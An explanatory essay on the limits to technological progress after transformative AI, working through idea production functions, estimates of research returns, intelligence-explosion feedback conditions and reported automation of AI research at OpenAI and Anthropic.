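# How fast technology could advance after transformative AI: human understanding, physical limits and economic limits

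## What is the question, and which limits are in dispute?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many kinds of AI might do so, but here the term means AI that can do nearly all the thinking that research needs, because the pace of discovery depends on that kind in particular. Such a system could pick problems, read the literature, form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results.

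So far, the supply of trained people has limited how much research the world can do. A scientist takes decades to train, and Noah Smith argues on his economics blog, Noahpinion, that a tenfold increase in the number of researchers would lower their average quality, because the ablest people already tend to go into the hardest fields. Artificial researchers would need chips and electricity instead of schooling. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates that an organisation could run about twenty times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by taking computing power from other jobs, or within weeks by installing new hardware. The number of human scientists would then no longer set the pace of discovery. The question is what would limit it instead, and how fast discovery could go before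 reaching that limit.

The AI of late 2026 falls short of this. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the gain to AI, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both figures concern research on AI itself, most of which happens on computers. OpenAI cautioned that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence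 that its assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Discovery, invention and deployment

"Progress" covers discovery (finding a result), invention (making a device or method that works) and deployment (bringing it into wide use). These can happen decades apart.

Rentosertib is an experimental drug, now in a Phase III trial, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. About 5 million people have the disease, and median survival is three to four years. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI software to search for a target (a molecule in the body that a drug might act on) and chose a protein called TNIK. The discovery was that TNIK helps drive the scarring. Nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, according to Zuojun Xu, who leads the current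 trial (quoted in Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company then used generative AI to design a molecule that blocks the protein, according to its announcement, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026).

A molecule becomes a treatment only if it works in people. An early trial, Phase IIa, enrolled 71 patients in China. After twelve weeks, those who took 60 mg a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo had lost 20.3 millilitres. *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, in Excélsior, reports these figures and adds that the trial's researchers called for larger and longer studies. The larger trial, Phase III, gave its first patient a dose in September 2026. It is to enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. Xu expects approval three to four years after the start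 of Phase III "under favorable conditions", which would mean 2029 or 2030. No regulator has approved the drug so far. Deployment would come after approval, once factories make the drug, doctors prescribe it and somebody pays for it.

These stages overlap. If patients on rentosertib do no better than those on placebo, that will cast doubt on TNIK as a target as well as on the molecule, so the trial tests both the discovery and the invention. The distinction still matters because a limit on one stage need not limit the others. Discoveries can accumulate while a slow trial runs, since Insilico Medicine can keep looking for targets and designing molecules during the patients' 52 weeks. The company reports that it nominated nine new candidates for development in 2026 by late August.

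They can also wait for engineering. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Deployment can also continue after discovery has stopped. If nobody found anything new from tomorrow on, hospitals and factories would still spend years adopting what people already know.

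### What "bounded" can mean

The claim that technological progress is bounded can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The mildest limit is that progress speeds up less than AI does. This may already be happening at Anthropic. Staff who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, while METR estimated that the pace of improvement in the company's models had doubled. The figure of 12 comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the true gap may be much smaller. But such a gap implies no ceiling, since progress that lags behind AI can keep accelerating for as long as AI does.

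A stronger claim is that progress has a top speed that more or better AI cannot raise. Suppose researchers must see the results of a year-long trial of one generation of a drug before they can design the next. Progress could then continue indefinitely, but with at most one generation a year, however good the thinking between trials.

The third claim is that progress ends because little is left to find. Noahpinion traces the idea to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who said that "we cannot find more than once a system of the world to establish." Discovery could end this way even if nothing limited its speed, and faster research would use up what is left sooner.

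Progress can also have both a top speed and an end. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite natural systems, very fast growth usually meets friction and bends into an S-shaped curve. If the curve plots the level of technology over time, its steepest part is the top speed and its flat top is the end. They add that nobody knows where the bend lies for AI research.

### Measuring progress and what goes into it

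Economists usually measure the level of technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. If a bakery with the same staff and ovens bakes 3% more bread than last year, its TFP has risen by 3%. The measure is crude because it also reflects better management and errors in the data.

TFP also reflects new technology only once it is deployed. Rentosertib's discovery adds nothing to TFP while the drug is in trials, and many similar discoveries would leave TFP almost unchanged for years. Science could therefore already be speeding up a lot even if, as Noahpinion says, it is far too early to tell how much AI will speed up TFP growth.

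Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate, output grows about sevenfold in a century. Achieving the same increase in a decade would require growth of about 22% a year. Epoch AI likens a tenfold acceleration of growth to a century of technological progress in ten years, but doubts that output is the right measure, because a world a hundred times richer might or might not have sent people to the stars. Questions about a particular technology therefore have to be considered separately.

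The input is research effort, the total amount of useful research work done by people or AI, measured in equivalent human researchers. Growth models use it in an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. Equivalence is hard to measure, and a head count misleads even when all the researchers are people. Ekerdt and Wu, in 2024 work quoted by Noahpinion, estimate that the expansion of American research lowered the average ability of researchers by 37% to 53%. Converting AI work is harder still. Infobae reports that by October 2026 each OpenAI researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day. But some of the company's researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that people must review closely, so 5.7 agent-days should not be counted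 as 5.7 extra researchers.

The binding limit is the constraint that sets the pace at a given moment. Relaxing any other constraint changes little. For example, while the drug rentosertib is in its Phase III trial, a better program for designing molecules would not speed up its approval. When a binding limit eases, another constraint becomes binding, and different fields can have different binding limits at the same time.

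How tightly a scarce input binds depends on how easily other inputs can replace it, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Take a laboratory whose output depends on thinking and on experiments, with equal weight on each today. Let *T* and *E* be the amounts of thinking and experiments as multiples of today's amounts. With an elasticity of 0.5, the economists' standard formula gives

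output = 1 / (0.5/*T* + 0.5/*E*).

If AI multiplies thinking by ten while experiments stay the same, then *T* = 10 and *E* = 1, and output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times today's. With a hundred times the thinking, output is about 1.98 times today's. Because 0.5/*E* stays at 0.5, more thinking alone can never raise output above twice today's.

For an elasticity σ other than 1, the general formula is output = (0.5*T*^ρ + 0.5*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. At exactly 1, output is the square root of *T* times *E*. The same laboratory, with experiments still at today's level, then fares as follows:

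| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the thinking | Output with 100 times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |

Any elasticity below 1 produces a ceiling, but the ceiling may be too far away to matter. At 0.9, the laboratory could reach 512 times today's output, and over the first hundredfold increase in thinking it does nearly as well as a laboratory with no ceiling. So knowing only that the elasticity is below 1 settles little. The ceiling also rises with the scarce input. At an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory that doubles its experiments raises its ceiling from 2 to 4 times today's output. At an elasticity of exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but a hundred times the thinking still yields only ten times the output.

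Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has used a similar model to ask how much Anthropic's research speeds up when coding gets faster. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, and neither coding nor the rest of the work can substitute for the other, even instant coding can at most double output, because the rest still takes as long as before. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

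### The candidate limits

Growth economists emphasize necessary tasks that improve slowly and so hold down total output. Jones calls these tasks "weak links" and expects them to delay the large gains from AI.

Laboratory scientists stress the limits set by experiments, because more thinking doesn't make cells grow or patients respond faster. Genewein and colleagues, who are AI researchers, acknowledge that digital scientists running at superhuman speed would still have to wait for experimental results.

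Critics of AI-driven science doubt that discovery can go far if people know that a result works but don't understand it well enough to explain why or reason from it to new cases.

Some futurists expect that a large enough population of AI researchers would quickly develop any technology that physics allows. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, comes close to this view. She thinks a civilisation of superhuman AI agents would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machinery built to atomic precision) within a year or two. Epoch AI, which quotes her, replies that the time would depend on how hard each technology is to develop, and that almost nobody has tried to work that out.

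No single group argues for the other proposed limits. Research may get harder as the easy results run out, or its steps may have to be done in sequence. Energy, chips and factories may grow too slowly, and people may be unable to check results as fast as AI produces them. Societies may also choose to go slower than they could. ETV Bharat reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up.

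## How much faster would discovery go if research effort were the only limit?

Suppose experiments took no time, energy and factories never ran short, and people could check any result instantly. The pace of discovery would then depend only on the amount of research effort and how hard the remaining discoveries were to make. Growth economists describe this case with an idea production function. The other limits could only make discovery slower than this function implies.

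### The equation and its steady state

In its usual form the equation is

g_A = α·S^λ·A^(−β).

*A* is the level of technology, which economists measure using TFP, and g_A is its yearly growth rate. *S* is research effort, and the constant α scales the equation to fit the data.

The exponent λ measures crowding, or how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.75, or about 1.7.

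The exponent β measures fishing out, the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate, as the economist Paul Romer assumed in his 1990 model. If β is 1, the same researchers add the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage growth rate falls. If β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too.

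In a steady state, technology grows at a constant rate. If research effort grows at a rate g_S, then S^λ grows at λ·g_S. Meanwhile A^(−β) shrinks at β·g_A. For g_A to stay constant the two must cancel, so λ·g_S = β·g_A, and therefore

g_A = λ·g_S/β.

In the long run, then, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the growth rate of research effort and doesn't depend on the amount of effort. A single doubling of effort speeds up progress for a while, but the extra advances make further ones harder, and growth falls back to its old rate. Progress stays faster only if research effort keeps growing faster than it did before.

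### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The main evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with its results across industries, products and firms. The paper estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of college-educated men. For the United States as a whole, that number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has stayed flat or fallen.

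Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density grew by about 35% a year throughout, but Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity (growth per researcher) fell by about 7% a year. Among listed companies the average fall was about 10% a year, according to *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a Stanford University summary of the working paper.

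For the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 if there is no crowding, or 2.4 if λ is 0.75. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses β = 2.4 and λ = 0.75. With those values, each time the level of technology doubles, the world needs about nine times the research effort to keep technology growing at the same rate.

Some critics accept these figures but dispute the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth from a constant research force as the benchmark. A forum post, *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas*, compares research spending to fuel and economic growth to speed. Expecting constant fuel to produce constant percentage gains in speed would also give a β of about 3. The objection is partly right, because researchers who add the same absolute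 amount every year produce a β of 1 even though no advance has become harder. But that accounts for only about a third of the β of 3.1.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute much of the decline to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded. The number of American researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, mostly because many more people attended college.

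Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from pay. As colleges expanded, graduates' earnings spread further apart, and people who left research earned about 8% less than those who stayed. From these patterns, their model estimates that researchers' average ability fell by 49%. If TFP grows 1.5% a year and there is no crowding, head count growth of 2.6% a year implies a β of about 1.7. Correcting for ability lowers the growth of effective research effort to about 1.4% a year and β to 0.93, which is very near the case in which equal effort brings equal absolute gains.

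The estimate depends on the strong assumption that the spread in graduates' pay widened entirely because of ability. In a July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence from patents. They find that inventors who first patented in the 2010s received roughly 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They caution that the same pattern could arise if newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute.

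The correction is encouraging for AI because every copy of an AI researcher is equally able. MacAskill and Moorhouse also make this point, but they treat falling ability as part of crowding and conclude that λ for AI would be closer to 1. Ekerdt and Wu distinguish the two effects, with ability falling as researchers become a larger *share* of the workforce and crowding depending on their *number*. Copying AI systems would avoid the fall in ability but might still lead to crowding.

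Fort and coauthors raise a different challenge in work summarised by EIG, an American economic policy group. Using more than four decades of data on firms' research, patents and growth, they found that firms get no fewer ideas per research dollar than before, and perhaps more. Firms also turn ideas into growth about as well as they used to. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that the problem is markets, which have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity. Patents are an uncertain count of ideas, because firms can patent smaller advances. Moore's law is also hard to explain this way, because chip density is a technical measure that depends little on how well markets spread new products. But if markets are the problem elsewhere, β overstates how hard discovery has become, and faster discovery might barely raise TFP.

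### Why research might get harder, or might not

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that first-rate findings grow only with the logarithm of total effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same number. Researchers begin with what they can observe under ordinary conditions, then need higher energies, lower temperatures or finer measurements, which require increasingly expensive apparatus. Without crowding, the idea production function behaves similarly. In the long run, each tenfold increase in cumulative effort multiplies technology by a fixed factor, about 2.1 if β is 3.1.

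The economist Martin Weitzman offered a reason for optimism in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), proposing that new ideas are mostly combinations of old ones. Thomas Edison's lighting network, for example, combined his electric bulb with the existing idea of distributing gas. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. The limit is the capacity to find the useful combinations and develop them.

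The two accounts are compatible. A field can have endless combinations left to try and still yield less per researcher if most combinations are worthless and sorting through them takes longer as they multiply. AI might do this sorting well, by ranking candidate molecules or materials before anyone tests them. It is less clear whether AI will lead research towards unfamiliar combinations.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger advances when they succeed. AI makes distant combinations easier, so at first firms choose ideas that are further apart. But AI also helps competitors, so a successful firm keeps its temporary monopoly for less time. Under certain conditions, once AI does enough of the research tasks, firms go back to small, safe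 improvements. Overall growth may continue to rise because successes come more often, or it may peak and decline. The mechanism depends on firms competing for profits, so it would apply less to research that governments or charities fund.

The effects observed so far are mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hao and coauthors of papers published since 1980, in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63%. They also cite Hill and Stein, who found in 2026 that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, drew basic research towards proteins whose structures had been unknown. A tool can evidently draw research to neglected topics if it supplies the missing data, but publishing more papers on fewer topics looks more like researchers crowding into the same areas.

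### A century in a decade, recalculated

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function to ask how much research effort would produce a century in a decade. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, and assume that without AI the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. The steady-state formula then gives TFP growth of 0.75 × 4%/2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century at that rate multiplies TFP by about 3.5. (Output would rise by more, since labour and capital grow too.)

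Fitting this into ten years requires technology to grow ten times as fast. To start at that speed, S^0.75 must rise tenfold, so research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. The difficulty of improving technology then rises ten times as fast as before, so effort must keep growing at 40% a year, ten times its old rate. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by 1.4^10, or about 29. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or roughly 620, which gives their figure of a 600-fold rise or more.

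That figure is somewhat low. The steady-state formula uses continuous growth rates, and 40% growth compounded continuously multiplies effort by 55 in ten years, which brings the total increase to nearly 1,200-fold. Assuming an immediate 21-fold jump is also optimistic, even if organisations can copy artificial researchers quickly. If research effort instead grows at a constant rate from the first day, it has to rise about 2,700-fold over the ten years, or 2.2-fold every year.

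With Ekerdt and Wu's correction for ability, which gives a β of 0.93, about a hundredfold rise in research effort would be enough to produce a century of progress in a decade, assuming no crowding and initial TFP growth of 1.5%. Without the correction, the same calculation requires about a 270-fold rise.

In their conservative scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse have research effort grow fivefold each year for the ten years after AI matches human researchers, about ten-million-fold in all. The equation has an exact solution for this case. Set *A* and *S* to 1 at the start, so that α equals the initial growth rate of 0.0125. Then

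A^β = 1 + β × 0.0125 × (the sum of S^λ over the decade).

If effort grows fivefold a year, S^0.75 grows 3.34-fold a year, and its integral over ten years is about 145,000. Multiplying by 2.4 × 0.0125 and adding 1 gives about 4,340, and 4,340^(1/2.4) is 33. After the decade, TFP would be 33 times its starting level, equivalent to about 280 years of progress at the old rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse report a 50-fold rise and more than 300 years. Both results are far above the 3.5-fold rise that equals a century of progress at the old rate, so the difference hardly matters to their argument.

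### Where the growth in AI research effort comes from

The most important assumption here is the fivefold yearly growth, which MacAskill and Moorhouse base on trends in AI development. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year. Together, these trends raise effective training computation more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that this tenfold gain also cuts the computation needed to run a model of fixed ability by a factor of ten. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the share of it used for research stays the same, the number of AI researchers rises 25-fold a year.

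The weak step is converting gains in training into lower running costs. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it by citing a 500-fold fall in price in under three years for models as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in late 2022. But that comparison uses a general-knowledge test, so it provides little evidence about the cost of work at a researcher's level. In a footnote, they also derive a less favourable relation, in which halving the running cost takes four times the effective training computation. A tenfold gain in training would then make models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run, and the population of AI researchers would grow eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

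The conservative scenario allows for this. It assumes that training runs stop growing, while algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running models doubles each year, for a combined fivefold yearly gain. The aggressive scenario keeps the full 25-fold rate, partly by assuming that AI speeds up its own improvement. Both scenarios exceed the 2.2-fold yearly growth needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

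These trends date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence on how close AI is to matching human researchers is the most out of date. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote before OpenAI released GPT-5, and relied on METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put it at roughly four months. Faster doubling means AI would match human researchers sooner, but we can't infer from this how fast research effort would grow afterwards, when the limits on chips and electricity might be tighter.

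### How far the equation can be stretched

The historical record covers a 23-fold rise in research effort over some eight decades, or about four and a half doublings. A ten-million-fold rise in ten years would be more than 23 doublings, and even the 2,700-fold rise is more than eleven. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the equation to research effort that grows by 400% a year, though economists fitted it to effort that grew by about 4% a year.

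Slow, steady growth also makes it hard to estimate λ and β separately. When research effort and technology both grow at nearly constant rates, the data mostly show the ratio λ/β. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that crowding is hard to separate from fishing out. Many pairs of values therefore fit the past about equally well but imply quite different effects from a sudden surge in research effort. For each pair in the table, 4% growth in research effort produces 1.25% growth in TFP.

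| λ | β | Years of progress in a decade if effort grows fivefold a year | Rise in effort needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 310 | 900-fold |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 280 | 2,700-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 220 | 27,000-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 86 | 32-million-fold |

So research effort would still deliver a century of progress in a decade unless λ is below about 0.27, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence from Jones and Williams that λ is above 0.5. But that evidence comes from research workforces of ordinary size. A value of λ that holds when a field gains a few laboratories each year may not hold when its workforce grows fivefold each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version in which growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort, and in that version it is no longer clear that a century of progress would fit in a decade.

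Published estimates of β also vary widely. The values that Ekerdt and Wu collect from earlier work on long-run growth correspond to a β between 2.6 and 20. They also cite Peters (2019), whose study of Germany's post-war population expulsions corresponds to a β of only 0.12. His estimate is the most interesting here because the expulsions changed local populations suddenly, though regional growth after a war is only distantly related to AI research. With no crowding and initial TFP growth of 1.25%, the ten-million-fold rise still yields about 200 years of progress if β is 5, and 57 years if β is 20.

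Low values of β cause the opposite problem. At Ekerdt and Wu's 0.93, without crowding, the same rise in effort makes TFP about 200,000 times higher within the decade. That figure is not believable, because the equation puts no ceiling on technology and gives a result for any rise in effort, however large. The claim that progress would speed up at least tenfold is much safer than any estimate of how much more it would speed up.

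Past research effort also included more than thinking. Bloom and colleagues derive their count of researchers from total research spending, which paid for instruments and materials as well as salaries. An AI workforce adds thinking without adding laboratories in proportion, so in any field that depends on experiments, ten million times as much thinking would speed up discovery less than the equation implies.

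## Would automated research keep speeding itself up?

The calculations behind a century of progress in a decade take the growth of AI research effort as given. But AI systems could produce some of that growth themselves, because they would also do research on AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), notes that the argument relies on repetition, with each machine designing a better one.

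Machines that design better machines won't necessarily cause an explosion, because the gains may shrink with each generation. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50% better, the successor designs one that is 25% better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on the last, but none is ever more than about 2.4 times as good as the first. Whether there is an explosion depends on how fast the gains grow compared with the difficulty of finding more.

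### The feedback condition

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a condition. They track algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

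Efficiency affects its own rate of improvement in two ways. Past advances can directly make further ones easier or harder to find. More efficient algorithms also produce more capable models, which can do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link in these feedback loops with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. (This differs from the elasticity of *substitution*.) A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8%, the loop has a strength of 0.4.

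Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. The threshold is 1 because a growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the level already reached. When efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement has to more than double for the growth rate to rise.

Take a case in which the direct effect is 0.4, efficiency is initially growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, and the number of people and chips stays fixed. The outcome then depends on the loop through capability:

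| Loop through capability | Total | First doubling of efficiency | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 8.1 months | 28 months | 13.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 months | 2.0 months | 3.4 years |

With a total of 1.2, the doublings come so fast that efficiency reaches infinity after 4.6 years, which economists call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since some limit would intervene first, but the equation might still describe a long stretch of progress before then. Ord also shows that progress can accelerate forever without a singularity. A singularity would require the time for each trip round the loop to shrink towards zero, but training a model can currently take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*,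 a 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group of academics and staff of several AI companies.

Progress can be fast even if the total is below 1. In the table's slowest case, efficiency rises a thousandfold in under 14 years. The condition also assumes fixed computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's values, once AI matches human researchers, research effort would need to grow about 2.2-fold a year to fit a century of progress into a decade. New chips alone could supply that growth for as long as the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year. Self-sustaining acceleration matters most if growth in the supply of chips slows, or if progress is to go far beyond a century in a decade.

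### What full automation would do

If AI does all AI research, the idea production function gives a simple version of the condition. On a fixed stock of chips, running models twice as efficiently doubles the number of AI researchers. Research effort then grows in proportion to efficiency, and the total strength of the loops is 1 − β + λ. This exceeds 1 if λ/β, known as the returns to research effort, exceeds 1.

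For the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse's values of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β give returns (λ/β) of 0.31, so AI research would need much higher returns than research in general to keep speeding itself up. Researchers estimate the returns to AI research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which equals λ/β in the steady state. This method assumes that crowding would be no worse among AI researchers than it has been among human researchers, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the conventional model on this point.

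In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied this method to several fields of AI research and got central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns stayed in that range and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

The estimates are very uncertain. The central value is 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. Ho and Whitfill also used data on AI laboratories, where efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year and staff at 0.85, which implies returns of about 1.3. But laboratories were adding computing power even faster than staff. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, returns to extra thinking alone fall to about a third of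 that, well below 1. So the result depends more on how much past progress came from computing power than on the measured growth rates.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the most recent estimate, starts from a different problem with the standard equation. The equation lets more researchers make up for less ability, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Both have to improve quickly for research to keep speeding up, because the tasks that still need people slow down the rest if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more and more work if only the share of tasks grows.

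To estimate how fast the share grows, Tadepalli combined the time people needed for 96 test tasks with METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. On the fitted curve, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while the return for efficiency is only 1.07. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion.

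Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, which is the more useful result. This ranking depends on the assumption that research tasks are hard for AI because they are long. If AI could do month-long projects but still chose poor problems, the share of tasks left to people would shrink more slowly than the curve implies. The model also omits the computing power laboratories use for training and experiments.

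### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research has already crossed the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. One point on the index is a small step, about the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

The calculation multiplies three numbers. The first is the return to research, which is 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the number of points the index gains when computation or efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), which is around 6.5. The third, *x*, is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point. Acceleration is self-sustaining if 1 × *x* × 6.5 is greater than 1, so each extra point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

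They estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies of that period didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff rated themselves about four times as productive with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

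Even 9% seems too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold rating is very likely an overestimate. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's assessment of part of an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Researchers' labour is also only one input to research, so making researchers four times as productive raises research effort less than fourfold.

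Other weaknesses could push the result the other way. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect recent models to have added more per point than earlier ones. The threshold is also uncertain. They assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a newer estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of AI development. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so their 9% would be enough for research to keep speeding itself up. The loop is probably below the threshold, but the data don't rule out that it is above it.

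Another problematic assumption is that better algorithms are as good as more computation. Gundlach and coauthors, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that many algorithmic advances bring larger gains in larger training runs. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop raising capability until developers had more computing power for training. But laboratories may have found such algorithms because they expected to keep scaling up, so they might look for different ones if their supply of chips stopped growing.

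### What the laboratories measure

AI laboratories report that AI is doing much more of their work. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In August, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

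According to Tadepalli, Anthropic calculated its 26% figure by dividing its work into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI had automated each one. The company didn't publish the categories or their ratings, so outsiders can't work out which tasks remain. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would require AI to help with tasks people still lead, or more staff and chips.

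The figures also get smaller as they get closer to measuring progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise between 2024 and mid-2026 in the lines of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day. Staff rated their own gain as fourfold, and METR's survey of technical workers more generally found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, although by November METR estimated that the pace had doubled. The gaps exist partly because people have to check the extra code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this checking as the new constraint at the company.

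Self-ratings rose from fourfold in April to about twelvefold by the autumn. If that rise came from a gain of fewer than about seven index points, Cunningham and colleagues' method would put the loop above the threshold. But the gap between the self-ratings and METR's estimate makes that conclusion unreliable.

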